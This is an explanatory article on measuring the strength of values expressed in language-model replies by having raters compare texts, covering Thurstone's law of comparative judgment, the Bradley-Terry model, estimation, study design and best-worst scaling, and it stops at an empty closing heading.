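# Measuring how strongly model text expresses a value by comparing texts

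## What value intensity is and why texts are compared

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write replies that express support for or opposition to values such as kindness, tradition or pleasure. Value intensity is how strongly a text supports or opposes one named value. Researchers measure it in two main ways. They either ask for a number for each text by itself, which is called a direct rating, or show two or more texts together and ask which one expresses the value most strongly. The comparative method comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli such as weights and tones. Psychologists applied it to opinions in the 1920s.

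Suppose a woman has saved for years to buy a watch. The hospice in her village, which has nursed several people she knows, is now short of money, and she asks a model whether to donate the sum or buy the watch. A model could give any of these replies:

- Reply A: "Give it to the hospice. These are your friends and neighbours, and their comfort in their last weeks matters more than anything you could wear."
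- Reply B: "You saved for the watch, so buy it and enjoy it. If there is something left over, a small donation would be a nice gesture."
- Reply C: "Buy the watch. Other people's troubles aren't yours to pay for, and the village will go on asking for as long as you go on giving."

A study compares texts on a single value, called the target value. If that value is benevolence, roughly care for the people close to one, nearly every reader will rank A above B and B above C. Readers will find it much harder to agree on how many points out of nine B deserves.

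### Four questions about a text

"How benevolent is this reply?" runs together at least four questions, and studies of LLM values have asked different ones.

Many studies check only whether a value is present. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026), for example, prompts an LLM with a conversation and a list of 15 values, and the LLM returns the names of those it finds, or "none". If a value counts as present whenever a text deals with it, replies A, B and C all get the same label, because C also discusses the neighbours' welfare, although only to dismiss it.

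Whether a text supports or opposes a value is a separate matter. Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, trained one program to detect whether a Reddit post bears on a value and another to detect the post's stance towards it. Their results show why they needed both, since r/atheism and r/religion are both listed among the forums where tradition is most present. To test the presence detector, they told annotators to rank posts by how related they were to a value, regardless of stance. Under that instruction, reply C could rank above reply B on benevolence.

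A and B differ in how strongly they express the value. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, criticize evaluations of LLM values because they often detect whether a value is present but don't measure its strength, or measure it with coarse ratings.

Finally, centrality is how much of the text the value takes up. A reply D could spend four paragraphs on watch prices, insurance and resale, then close with "but no watch is worth a dying neighbour's comfort". Its support for benevolence would be about as strong as A's but would take up only one sentence.

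| Reply | Benevolence present? | Direction | Strength | Central to the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | supports | strong | yes |
| B | yes | supports | weak | no |
| C | yes | opposes | strong | yes |
| D | yes | supports | strong | no |

Value intensity combines direction and strength but not centrality. It runs from strong opposition through a neutral region to strong support, so C belongs at the bottom even though its language is as forceful as A's. Some rating scales start at zero and have no grades for opposition, so a reply that ignores a value and one that attacks it can get the same grade. In a research note on the forum LessWrong, Tim describes a dataset with grades from 0 to 6. In one example, a model refuses to explain how police recover deleted files, and the refusal gets 2 for "legal justice" and 0 for "experience sharing".

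The wording of a comparison must address the same problem. "Which reply expresses benevolence more strongly?" is a fair question about A and B but ambiguous for B and C, because a rater could mistake C's vehemence for strength. Raters need to be told that any support ranks above any opposition, and probably also that a forceful sentence counts in full even in a long reply.

### Expressing a value and holding it

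None of these four questions is about what the model itself values. The psychologist Louis Thurstone distinguished what people express from what they hold in *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928). He used "attitude" for everything a person feels and thinks about a topic, and "opinion" for a verbal expression of it. An opinion is imperfect evidence of an attitude, because the speaker may be lying or just being polite. Thurstone didn't think actions were a safe alternative, since people can disguise those too. When people distort their views, he wrote, the scale still measures the attitude they want others to believe they have.

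A prompt can easily produce the gap in a language model. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models dilemmas that set one value against another, such as a plan for total surveillance to prevent terrorism. The models answered with no role, in a role on one side (a security official), or in a role on the other (a civil-rights activist). For each of ten values, the researchers checked whether a model expressed the value most strongly in the role that favoured it, less strongly with no role, and least strongly in the opposing role. That strict order held in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. To distinguish playing a role from endorsing it, they scored each response from 1 to 6 for how far it complied with a value and from −2 to +2 for whether it criticised or defended that value.

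Some researchers argue that models hold values. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, define an LLM's values as a "latent and stable preference structure" and put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models to look for one. They found that the more advanced models cluster tightly, away from the wide spread of human survey answers, and they conclude that the structure exists. They also found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were often inconsistent on a subjective task, predicting the emoji for a tweet. Both models gave inconsistent answers to over half the queries across five identical runs, with randomness set low.

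The two results are more compatible than their titles suggest, because a model can have a default and still depart from it when asked. But even if Zhang, Chen and colleagues are right, one reply is weak evidence of the values a model holds. Asking the model directly is also unreliable, since *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports only a weak link, across ten models, between the values they declare and the values in their decisions. Both sides have to measure value expression, meaning the support or opposition that a reader finds in a text, before they can argue about what explains it.

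Intensity also differs from priority. Priority is about which value a model puts first when two conflict, such as benevolence and hedonism in the watch question. Tim's post measures this for 3,302 values by treating each question as a contest between two of them, whereas measuring intensity means comparing texts on a single value. A reply could praise the hospice and the pleasure of a fine watch equally warmly, then recommend the watch. It would score high on both values, and the scores would not show which option it recommended.

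### Schwartz's list of values

Most of this research takes its target values from the theory of basic values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz set out in 1992. He defines basic values as goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's or a group's life. The theory lists ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They are arranged in a circle, where neighbouring values share a motive and opposite values conflict. As Schwartz (2022) summarises it, openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence, the group that includes benevolence and universalism. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) later divided the same circle into 19 narrower values and stressed that it is a continuum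 with no natural boundaries. Raters can therefore confuse neighbouring values. Benevolence concerns people with whom one is in frequent contact, while universalism concerns all people and nature, so a gift to the village hospice falls under benevolence and a gift to famine relief abroad falls mostly under universalism. A rater given only the word "benevolence", without the definition, would probably count both gifts as benevolence. The comparative method doesn't depend on this list. Kim and colleagues also apply it to moral foundations, duties and rights, and it can be used for any value defined well enough for a rater to tell which text expresses more of it.

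### Why a number is hard to give

A rater is the person or model that makes the judgments. A language model used as a rater is called an LLM judge. Three difficulties arise when a person or an LLM judge rates reply B directly on a scale from 1 (strongly opposes benevolence) to 9 (strongly supports it).

Raters use the same scale differently. Suppose one rater gives replies A, B and C scores of 9, 6 and 1, while a stricter rater gives them 6, 4 and 2. They agree on the order, but studies rarely have every rater score every text. If the strict rater scores only A and the generous one scores only B, both replies get a 6, and the scores no longer show the clear difference between them. LLM judges also differ in how they score. When Kim and colleagues had several models score the same texts for the same values from −10 to 10, some texts received scores ranging from strongly negative to positive,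 depending on the model.

The same rater's scores also drift over time. Someone who has just read forty callous replies may find B rather kind and give it a 7, then give it a 5 the next morning. People who are unsure tend to fall back on the midpoint or on one comfortable value, and LLM judges also bunch their ratings on a few numbers, so texts that differ get identical scores.

The underlying problem is that ratings have no constant unit. The step from 5 to 6 may not be as large as the step from 8 to 9, even for one rater in a single sitting. In 1932 Hinckley, in *The Influence of Individual Opinion on Construction of An Attitude Scale*, repeated Thurstone's complaint that earlier attitude studies had not produced a scale with a constant unit.

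### Why a comparison is easier

Psychophysics gets around this by having people compare things, on the idea that they judge differences more consistently than absolute amounts. Hardly anyone can lift a metal cylinder and say what it weighs in grams, but most people holding one in each hand can say which is heavier and will give the same answer the next day.

Part of the advantage of comparing texts follows from logic alone. If a rater gives higher scores to texts that seem to express a value more strongly, the rater will choose the same text in a comparison whether those scores would have been generous, strict or unevenly spaced. The strict and generous raters above therefore both choose A.

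Drift needs a further argument, and Thurstone supplied it in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, using specimens of handwriting. A judge in a tolerant mood sees more merit than usual in one specimen, but at that moment sees more merit in the other one too. Write *a* and *b* for the strength a rater usually perceives in replies A and B, *m* for the mood of the moment, and *e* for whatever accident affects the reading of one reply alone. The perceived difference is then

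(*a* + *m* + *e*<sub>A</sub>) − (*b* + *m* + *e*<sub>B</sub>) = (*a* − *b*) + (*e*<sub>A</sub> − *e*<sub>B</sub>)

and the mood drops out. A direct rating keeps it.

Thurstone also described a contrast effect, which works the other way. An unusually fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse than it would alone, as a grey patch looks darker beside a white one, and this exaggerates the difference between them. He expected the effect to be weaker for complicated things like handwriting than for weights or greys, but offered this as a conjecture still to be tested. Contrast would hardly affect the choice between replies A and C, which is obvious anyway, but it could affect an estimate of how far apart they are.

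*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites studies going back to the 1940s in which human raters produced more robust rankings through pairwise comparisons, choosing which of two texts has more of some quality, than through direct ratings. For LLM judges, the paper finds that direct scores can do as well as comparisons if researchers process them carefully.

Comparing texts does not resolve disagreements between raters who interpret a text differently. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, describe a social media post saying that not all disabilities are visible. Their annotators agreed that the post expresses concern for all people and does not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some read the post as a strong reminder to be humble about what one can see of others, while others found little humility in it. These raters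 disagree about the post or about what humility is, so they would still disagree if they compared it with another post.

### From weights to attitudes

An experimenter can check raters' judgments of which cylinder is heavier by weighing the cylinders on a balance. No instrument provides such a check for judgments of benevolence. Thurstone addressed whether comparisons still measure anything without one.

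Thurstone arrived at his law of comparative judgment after growing bored with the classical methods he taught at the University of Chicago. In *The Measurement of Value* he recalls finding it more interesting to ask students which of two offences was more serious, or which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, than which of two weights was heavier. He tabulated the share of students who preferred each item to each other item, then spent months looking for a theory that fit the whole table well enough to recover a few erased entries from the rest. He thought the law's main feature was that it is "entirely independent of any physical measurement". Its unit is subjective, but data can still contradict the law, because a bad theory will fail to reproduce the table.

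The 1927 paper first requires the experimenter to specify what people are to judge, which must be something that each specimen can have more or less of, such as weight or the excellence of handwriting. *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* applied the law to the choices of 239 Chicago undergraduates among twenty nationalities. The predicted proportions differed from the observed ones by .03 on average, although the group was so mixed that there was good reason to expect a worse fit.

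*Attitudes Can Be Measured* extended comparison to written statements, the step that matters for model replies. Thurstone imagined several hundred readers ordering statements about war along a line from extreme pacifism to extreme militarism, with a neutral zone between them. He did not ask the readers for their own views. Disagreement among readers is a nuisance in direct ratings, but here it is used to estimate the distance between statements. If 90 per cent of readers find statement *a* more militaristic than statement *b*, and only 60 per cent find it more militaristic than statement *c*, then *a* lies closer to *c* than to *b*. If readers split 50–50, the two statements share a position.

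The paper brought Thurstone "a storm of criticism", as he recalls in a passage reprinted in *L.L. Thurstone and Controversy*, from people who took attitudes to be unmeasurable by definition. He had already answered them in the paper. No single number describes an attitude, but the same is true of a table, and people measure tables by choosing an attribute such as height or price. In *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, Thurstone (1929) made it a general postulate that a measurement describes only one attribute of an object. This is why texts are compared on a single target value. Reply A also says something about pleasure and duty, which a rater comparing replies on benevolence has to ignore.

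The analogy between attitudes and values is good but imperfect. An attitude in Thurstone's sense has a definite topic, such as war or Prohibition, whereas Schwartz holds that values apply across topics. The topic of a statement about war is explicit, but a rater has to infer the benevolence in a reply about a watch from its advice on what to do with some money, which leaves more room for raters to disagree.

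### Reliability and validity

Researchers have no instrument like a balance to check the scores against, so they assess reliability and validity instead. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent measurements agree, and validity is how well the scores measure what they are said to measure. Scores can be reliable without being valid. For example, an LLM judge that always picks the longer reply will give the same answers every time and agree with other judges that have the same bias. Its scores will be highly reliable, but they will measure length instead of the value.

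Thurstone relied heavily on consistency. He argued that nobody observes the true temperature of a room and that people infer it from thermometers that roughly agree. But he also proposed a test of validity. Just as a yardstick should measure the same way whether the object is a rug or a picture, a statement's position on the scale should not depend on the opinions of the people who sort the statements. To test this, several hundred militarists would build one scale, several hundred pacifists would build another from the same statements, and the researcher would check whether the two match. For model replies, the equivalent would be to have generous people and selfish people, or LLM judges from different companies, compare the same texts on benevolence. A match would not prove validity, since all the judges might favor long replies, but a mismatch would be strong evidence against it.

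### The parts of a comparative measurement

The results of a study like this depend on which texts it compares. Thurstone warned that a collection with no neutral statements could make a scale "break in two parts". If a study contains only replies like A and replies like C, every comparison between the two groups goes the same way, so the choices don't show how far apart the groups are. Including replies like B makes it possible to estimate that distance.

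The raters then need a question that names and defines the target value, with instructions for handling opposition and passing mentions. The rater can be a person, a crowd, or one or more LLM judges. Researchers then decide which texts to compare, how often, in what order on the page, and whether in pairs or larger sets. Three replies make only three pairs, but a hundred make 4,950, so most studies have to pick a sample.

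A statistical model turns the choices into a latent score for each text, which is its position on a scale that nobody observes directly. Reply A gets a high score because it wins most of its comparisons, and wins against high-scoring replies count for more than wins against low-scoring ones.

Comparing texts produces a scale without a meaningful zero. Subtracting one text's score from another's removes the effect of the rater's mood, but it also removes any other constant the scores share. Adding ten to the latent score of every reply would change no predicted choice. The choices alone therefore can't show where support for a value ends and opposition begins. Researchers who want a meaningful zero need information from outside the comparisons, which they can get by including texts whose position they already know.

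## Turning pairwise choices into a scale

Raters would hardly ever disagree about the three watch replies, which makes them a poor example for the arithmetic, because a statistical model infers distances from how often raters disagree. Three closer replies can take over the letters:

- Reply A: "Give the hospice the whole sum. The watch can wait."
- Reply B: "Give most of it to the hospice and put the rest towards a cheaper watch."
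- Reply C: "Split it evenly, half for the hospice and half for the watch."

Suppose raters pick text A as more benevolent than text B in 15 of 20 comparisons, and text B as more benevolent than text C in 15 of 20. Thurstone's law of comparative judgment and the Bradley-Terry model both turn these counts into distances between the texts. Their assumptions differ, but they give nearly the same results.

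### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Thurstone observed that a person who compares the same two specimens several times does not always choose the same one. He concluded that the impression a specimen makes varies from one occasion to the next around a most common value, which is the specimen's position on the scale. In each comparison, the rater picks the text that makes the stronger impression at that moment. Reply B can therefore occasionally beat reply A, when B seems unusually kind or A seems a little cold.

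Some texts produce more scattered impressions than others. Thurstone called this scatter "discriminal dispersion" and expected it to be large for ambiguous specimens. The post about invisible disabilities, for example, would have a wide spread on humility and probably a narrow one on concern for all people.

Write *a* and *b* for the positions of two texts, σ<sub>A</sub> and σ<sub>B</sub> for their spreads (as standard deviations), and *r* for the correlation between the two impressions within one comparison. The law is then

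*a* − *b* = *z*<sub>AB</sub> × √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² − 2*r*σ<sub>A</sub>σ<sub>B</sub>)

The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. The term *z*<sub>AB</sub> is A's share of wins converted into standard deviations on a bell curve, so it is 0 for 50 per cent, 0.67 for 75 per cent and 1.28 for 90 per cent. The more the impressions scatter, the further apart two texts must be to produce a given share of wins.

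Thurstone made the bell curve part of the scale's definition for one observer judging repeatedly. For a group of people who each judge once, the bell curve is an assumption, which he thought safe unless the group is "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Groups do split like that over values, so this condition needs more attention here than it did for handwriting.

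Nobody can use the law in its full form, because a separate *r* for every pair would give more unknowns than observed proportions. Thurstone therefore listed five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. Case V, the simplest, assumes that all texts have the same spread and that the two impressions in a comparison are uncorrelated. With the common spread as the unit, the law shrinks to

*a* − *b* = √2 × *z*<sub>AB</sub>

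For 15 wins in 20 this gives 1.414 × 0.674, or about 0.95.

Assuming zero correlation changes only the scale's unit if *r* is the same for every pair. A rater's mood lifts both impressions together, which makes *r* positive, but a constant *r* multiplies all the distances by the same amount. Unequal spreads distort the scale itself. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagines three handwriting specimens, each with a spread one and a half times that of the specimen below it. The distance from the second to the third is also one and a half times the distance from the first to the second. Yet judges would prefer the second to the first in 71 per cent of comparisons, and the third to the second equally often, so an analyst using Case V would wrongly space the specimens equally. Thurstone warned that nobody should assume equal spreads without an experimental test, and in *Stimulus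 Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* he set out to supply a criterion for choosing between Case V and a version with separate spreads.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model skips the impressions and states the probability directly:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

Here *a* and *b* are the latent scores of the two texts. If the scores are equal, each text wins half the time. The difference *a* − *b* is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins, so 15 wins to 5 gives odds of 3 and a difference of ln 3, about 1.10. This differs from Thurstone's 0.95 mainly because the two models use different units.

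The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in the late 1920s for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It has reappeared often since then, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects the ways of deriving it. Several start from a property that one might want the choices to have.

The best known is the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under this axiom, the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available. If a rater picks A three times as often as B when those are the only replies, the rater should still do so when C is added. Choices obey the axiom exactly when every item has a positive strength and the chance of picking it equals its share of the total strength in the set. For two items, this is the Bradley-Terry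 model, in which reply A has strength exp(*a*).

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that critics find the axiom too restrictive. In the standard counterexample, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time, and then a company adds an otherwise identical blue bus. Most people would expect the blue bus to replace some of the red bus trips and leave the car's share at a half, but the axiom implies that it falls to a third. Two near-identical paraphrases of reply A would cause the same problem in a set of texts. The objection matters less for pairwise comparison, where the rater never sees a third text, than for choices from larger sets and the Plackett-Luce model used to analyse them.

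The Bradley-Terry model also follows from Thurstone's account if the impressions have a different distribution. Hamilton and colleagues describe an argument by Thompson and Singh, who in 1967 treated a sensation as the result of many small stimuli. Thurstone's model results if the sensation is the average of the stimuli, which follows a bell curve, and the Bradley-Terry model results if it is the strongest of them. Applied loosely to texts, Thurstone's model would fit a reader who averages over all the sentences of a reply, and the Bradley-Terry model would fit one who goes by the most striking sentence. But the two models are so similar that it is rarely possible to tell from choices which one is right. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, reports very similar results from both and prefers his own model because it has more extensions.

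### Fitting the scores

With many texts and many pairs, no set of scores will match every observed proportion. Analysts usually pick the scores that make the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. If *c*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of times text *i* beat text *j*, the quantity to maximise is

L = the product, over all *i* and *j*, of P(*i* beats *j*)<sup>*c*<sub>ij</sub></sup>

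For the example, that is

L = P(A beats B)<sup>15</sup> × P(B beats A)<sup>5</sup> × P(B beats C)<sup>15</sup> × P(C beats B)<sup>5</sup>

If all three replies had the same score, every factor would be one half. L is about 187 times larger with both gaps at ln 3 than with equal scores, and no other pair of gaps gives a larger L. Multiplying the factors assumes the forty choices are independent, which is easy to forget when the same few people made all of them.

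At the maximum, each text's predicted number of wins against the opponents it met equals its actual number of wins. To find this solution, a computer starts with equal strengths and divides each text's wins by a sum that is larger when its opponents were weak to get its new strength. It repeats this with the new strengths until they stop changing. Bradley found that about ten rounds usually give strengths correct to four decimal places.

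One of his examples is a taste test of four versions of a product in which nobody compared the third version with the fourth. The fitted strengths are 0.229 for the third and 0.143 for the fourth, so the model predicts that the third would win 62 per cent of the time. That prediction is based entirely on how the two versions did against the first and the second.

### Testing the model with a third pair

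We can also use the first forty choices to predict how A would fare against C. Under the Bradley-Terry model the gaps add (1.10 + 1.10 = 2.20), so the odds multiply (3 × 3 = 9), and A should beat C 90 per cent of the time. Under Case V the *z* values add to 1.35, which gives about 91 per cent. Distinguishing 90 from 91 per cent would take thousands of comparisons, so the choice between the two models seldom matters much.

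Only the A–C result can contradict the model, because two gaps can reproduce any A–B and B–C proportions strictly between 0 and 100 per cent. If A beats C in 18 of 20 comparisons, the model fits all three results exactly. If A wins only 12, no scores reproduce all three results, and the maximum likelihood estimate is a compromise. Both gaps shrink from 1.10 to 0.49, which predicts 12.4 wins for A over B, where raters gave it 15, and 14.6 wins for A over C, where raters gave it 12.

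Bradley describes a test of whether such discrepancies are larger than chance would produce. It compares the model with an alternative in which each pair has its own free probability. For *t* texts with every pair compared, the test has (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)/2 degrees of freedom, which is the number of pairs minus the number of gaps the model can adjust. Three texts leave one degree of freedom. The test statistic for the 12-win result is about 4.5, and the usual 5 per cent cut-off is 3.84, so the test rejects the model. But any result from 13 to 20 wins passes, so with only 20 comparisons per pair, the test would not reject the model even if raters chose A over C 65 per cent of the time when the first two pairs predicted 90.

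The model easily passed the test of fit on the taste-test data, with a statistic of 2.02 on two degrees of freedom, and Bradley writes that it usually fits well in his long experience with food and consumer testing. When it failed, he often found that one or more of the products had a characteristic the others lacked, and that this swayed people's choices. A language model's reply that quotes scripture or makes a joke might sway choices in the same way. The statistical model also fails if A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, because no set of scores can produce that cycle.

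A model can fit pooled choices well even when the raters disagree. Bradley reanalysed a small test in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first judge preferred the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, while the second preferred it in 7 of 10. When the judges' choices were pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 times, so the roasts seemed similar in quality. Thurstone's worry about split groups applies here, and the remedy is to fit the model to each group of raters separately before pooling them.

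A good fit also doesn't prove that the spacing is right. Thurstone's law implies that the best of his three handwriting specimens would beat the worst in 84.5 per cent of comparisons. An analyst who wrongly assumed equal spreads would predict 86.6 per cent. No study of ordinary size could detect a difference of two points, so the analyst's scale would pass the test even though one of the two gaps is actually 50 per cent larger than the analyst thinks.

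### What the choices determine

Both models use only the differences between scores, so analysts have to choose a zero point by convention. One convention makes the scores sum to zero, which gives A, B and C scores of 1.10, 0 and −1.10. Another sets the score of a reference text to zero. With C as the reference, the scores are 2.20, 1.10 and 0. Every predicted choice is the same under both conventions.

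The convention affects how precise the scores look. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) proves that the sum-to-zero convention gives the smallest total variance. If the reference text appeared in only a few comparisons, its position is uncertain, and measuring every other text from it spreads that uncertainty over the whole scale. The paper therefore recommends summing to zero, which keeps the uncertainty with the texts that raters compared least.

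### Texts that never lose

Suppose A beats B in all 20 comparisons. Under the model, the probability of that result is 0.38 with a gap of 3, 0.87 with a gap of 5, and 0.999 with a gap of 10. A larger gap always fits slightly better, so there is no best estimate, and a program will either report a very large number or fail to converge.

*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that linking all the items through comparisons is not enough to prevent this. The mathematician Lester Ford gave the exact condition in 1957: for every way of dividing the texts into two groups, each group must contain a text that has beaten one in the other group. The condition fails if a single text or a whole group always wins against the rest, so the problem is likely in a study whose texts express only strong support or strong opposition.

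Butler, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describes a procedure based on graph theory for analysing an experiment in which some estimates do not exist. Bradley works through a version of the taste test in which two products always beat the other two. The choices still determine the ratio of strengths within each pair of products, and only the distance between the two pairs remains unknown.

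To get a finite score for every text, an analyst has to add something to the data. Bradley explains one Bayesian method as a set of imagined comparisons. The analyst decides how many to add for each pair and who wins them, and then fits the real and imagined choices together. The size of the addition matters a great deal for an undefeated text and very little for others:

| Imagined wins added to each side | Gap after 15 wins to 5 | Gap after 20 wins to 0 |
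|---|---|---|
| none | 1.10 | no finite value |
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 5.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 3.04 |

Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, uses a small penalty for the same purpose and finds in numerical studies that its size hardly affects the ranking. This is reassuring if only the order matters, but an estimate of how much more benevolent the top reply is than the second still depends partly on the prior.

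### Standard errors

For a single pair compared *n* times, the standard error of the gap is roughly 1/√(*np*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of wins. With 15 wins in 20 this is 0.52, so a 95 per cent interval for the gap between A and B runs from about 0.1 to 2.1. Twenty comparisons therefore show that A probably expresses more benevolence than B, but give only a very rough estimate of how much more.

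Errors add up along a chain. The gap between A and C, inferred through B, has a standard error of 0.73, so the predicted 90 per cent could be anything from 68 to 97. If 20 direct comparisons of A with C were added and A won 18 of them, the standard error would fall to 0.52.

For many texts at once, standard errors are calculated from the curvature of the log-likelihood around its maximum, known as the Fisher information. The sharper the peak, the more precise the scores, because small changes to them would fit the choices much worse. Wu and colleagues derive the standard errors this way under the sum-to-zero convention, for studies with a large number of raters. Thurstone's method lacked an equivalent for a long time, and *Louis Leon Thurstone in Monte Carlo* reports that some researchers abandoned his simple analysis because confidence intervals were so hard to obtain. The paper instead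 simulates paired comparison experiments on a computer to see how much the results vary.

A related technique, the bootstrap, resamples the actual choices with replacement, refits the model several hundred times and uses the spread of each score to measure its uncertainty. It can account for choices that are not independent. If twenty raters made fifty comparisons each, the analyst should resample whole raters, because one person's fifty choices all reflect that person's idea of benevolence. Resampling single choices would make the scores look more precise than they are.

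The problem is extreme with LLM judges. A model with its randomness turned down may give the same answer twenty times in a row. Those answers amount to one comparison, but the formula would count them as twenty wins and no losses. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* avoids repetition by recording the probability the model assigns to each answer. If the model gives A a probability of 0.75, that single pass provides roughly the same information as twenty people splitting 15 to 5, although the model's uncertainty may not match the disagreement among people.

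### Choosing which pairs to compare

The number of possible pairs is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so a thousand texts make 499,500. Studies of text compare a small fraction of them. The three political datasets in *Measuring Scalar Constructs* contain human choices about survey answers on immigration, campaign advertisements and statements in congressional hearings:

| Dataset | Texts | Pairs compared | Share of possible pairs | Average comparisons per text |
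|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 334 | 6,489 | 11% | 38 |
| Negative advertising | 935 | 9,489 | 2% | 20 |
| Grandstanding | 3,499 | 38,348 | 1% | 22 |

If each text is compared a fixed number of times, the total number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of texts instead of its square. Such sparse designs can work because the scaling model has few unknowns. For a hundred texts, it estimates 99 gaps between scale positions, while a full table would hold 4,950 proportions, one for each pair.

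The comparisons do have to link all the texts. If raters compare fifty replies to the watch question only with each other, and do the same with fifty replies about mass surveillance, the result is two separate scales. Raters can't tell from these whether the most benevolent watch reply expresses more benevolence than the most benevolent surveillance reply. They have to make some comparisons across the two prompts, even if those feel less natural.

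A single link between two groups of texts is enough to put them on one scale, but the result is fragile. If raters compared a hundred texts in a chain, each only with the next, the errors would add up along the chain. With twenty comparisons per pair and a 75 per cent win rate in each, the estimated gap between the two ends would have a standard error of about 5. The political datasets are much better connected. One would have to remove 33 texts from the immigration data, and 17 or 18 from each of the others, to split the remaining texts into unconnected groups.

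The simplest way to choose pairs is at random, with each text appearing about equally often. This is easy to defend. Fang and colleagues note that most of the statistical theory assumes the choice of which items to compare is unrelated to their scores, and random choice satisfies that assumption. But it wastes comparisons on unevenly matched texts. The information in one comparison is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that a given text wins, so it is greatest when the texts are evenly matched. If one text wins 99 per cent of the time, the analyst needs about 25 times as many comparisons to estimate the gap as precisely as for two equal texts. Thurstone made the same point in 1927, when he proposed giving less weight to a proportion of .99 than to one of .55.

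Adaptive designs use the results so far to choose the next pair. In *Active Evaluation*, Mohankumar and Khapra (2022) tested 13 such algorithms on 13 datasets of human comparisons between the outputs of translation, summarisation and similar systems. The best algorithm needed 80 per cent fewer human judgments to find the top system than a design that spread judgments evenly over all pairs. On one Turkish–English translation dataset, the number fell from 19,479 to 2,028. However, an algorithm looking for the best system can ignore any system that is clearly not the best. A scale of value intensity also needs good estimates for weak and opposing texts, so the saving would probably be much smaller.

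An adaptive design for a whole scale would instead pair texts whose current scores are close. Each comparison then provides more information, but chance results in early comparisons can affect which texts are paired later, and the ordinary standard errors may no longer be valid. Adaptive pairing can also inflate estimates of reliability. A cautious study could start with random pairs, refine the scores with adaptive ones, and keep a random sample of pairs out of the fitting to check the predictions.

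### Ties and reading order

Thurstone allowed no ties, and most studies still force a choice. This does little harm when raters are people, because they will split about evenly between two equally benevolent replies, and the scaling model will correctly give both the same score. Forcing a choice is more of a problem when neither reply has anything to do with the target value, because raters may then choose the one they like better.

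If raters can answer "equal", the analyst has to decide how to count those answers. Suppose raters call A and B equal in 15 of 20 comparisons, choose A in 4 and choose B in 1. Dropping the ties leaves odds of 4 to 1 and a gap of 1.39. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides, as Mohankumar and Khapra do, gives 11.5 to 8.5 and a gap of 0.30. The first figure makes A look clearly more benevolent, although raters saw no difference in three quarters of the comparisons.

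Bradley describes two extensions of the model that estimate the tendency to declare ties from all the pairs together. Rao and Kupper's 1967 version adds a threshold, and raters report a tie when the difference they perceive falls below it. Davidson's 1970 version makes a tie most likely between texts of equal strength and leaves the odds of A beating B unchanged, in keeping with Luce's axiom. Bradley found that the two versions give very similar results in practice and treated the choice between them as a matter of preference.

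The order of the texts on the page can also sway raters. Researchers commonly show each pair in both orders and average the results, which removes the advantage of coming first but slightly compresses the scale. Suppose the true odds for A over B are 3, and coming first doubles a text's odds. A then wins 86 per cent of the time when it comes first and 60 per cent when it comes second. The average is 73 per cent, which gives a gap of 0.99 instead of 1.10. Bradley says that balancing the orders is not exactly right, and he describes a model with one extra parameter that multiplies the odds of whichever text comes first. Fitting this model to the same data recovers the gap of 1.10.

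## Best-worst choices and rankings of several texts

A pairwise comparison gives one answer for every two texts a rater reads. Best-worst scaling gets more from the same reading. The rater sees a small set of texts, usually four, and picks the one that expresses the target value most and the one that expresses it least. One more reply to the watch question makes a set of four with replies A, B and C:

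- Reply D: "Buy the watch, and give the hospice whatever is left over."

Suppose a rater picks A as the most benevolent of four replies and D as the least. These two picks place A above B, C and D, and B and C above D, which settles five of the six pairs. Only the order of B and C remains unknown.

Picking the best and worst of *n* texts settles the order of 2*n* − 3 of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. This covers all three pairs in a set of three and five of the six in a set of four, but only nine of the fifteen in a set of six. Mohammad and Kiritchenko, in *Best-Worst Scaling vs. Rating Scale Annotation*, describe sets of four as particularly efficient for this reason.

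The wording again has to allow for texts that oppose the value, because a rater asked which reply "expresses benevolence least" might pick one that ignores benevolence over one that attacks it. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, faced the same problem with pleasant and unpleasant phrases, and asked for the most positive "(or least negative)" term and the most negative "(or least positive)" one. A study of benevolence could ask which reply supports it most or opposes it least, and which opposes it most or supports it least.

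### Where the method came from

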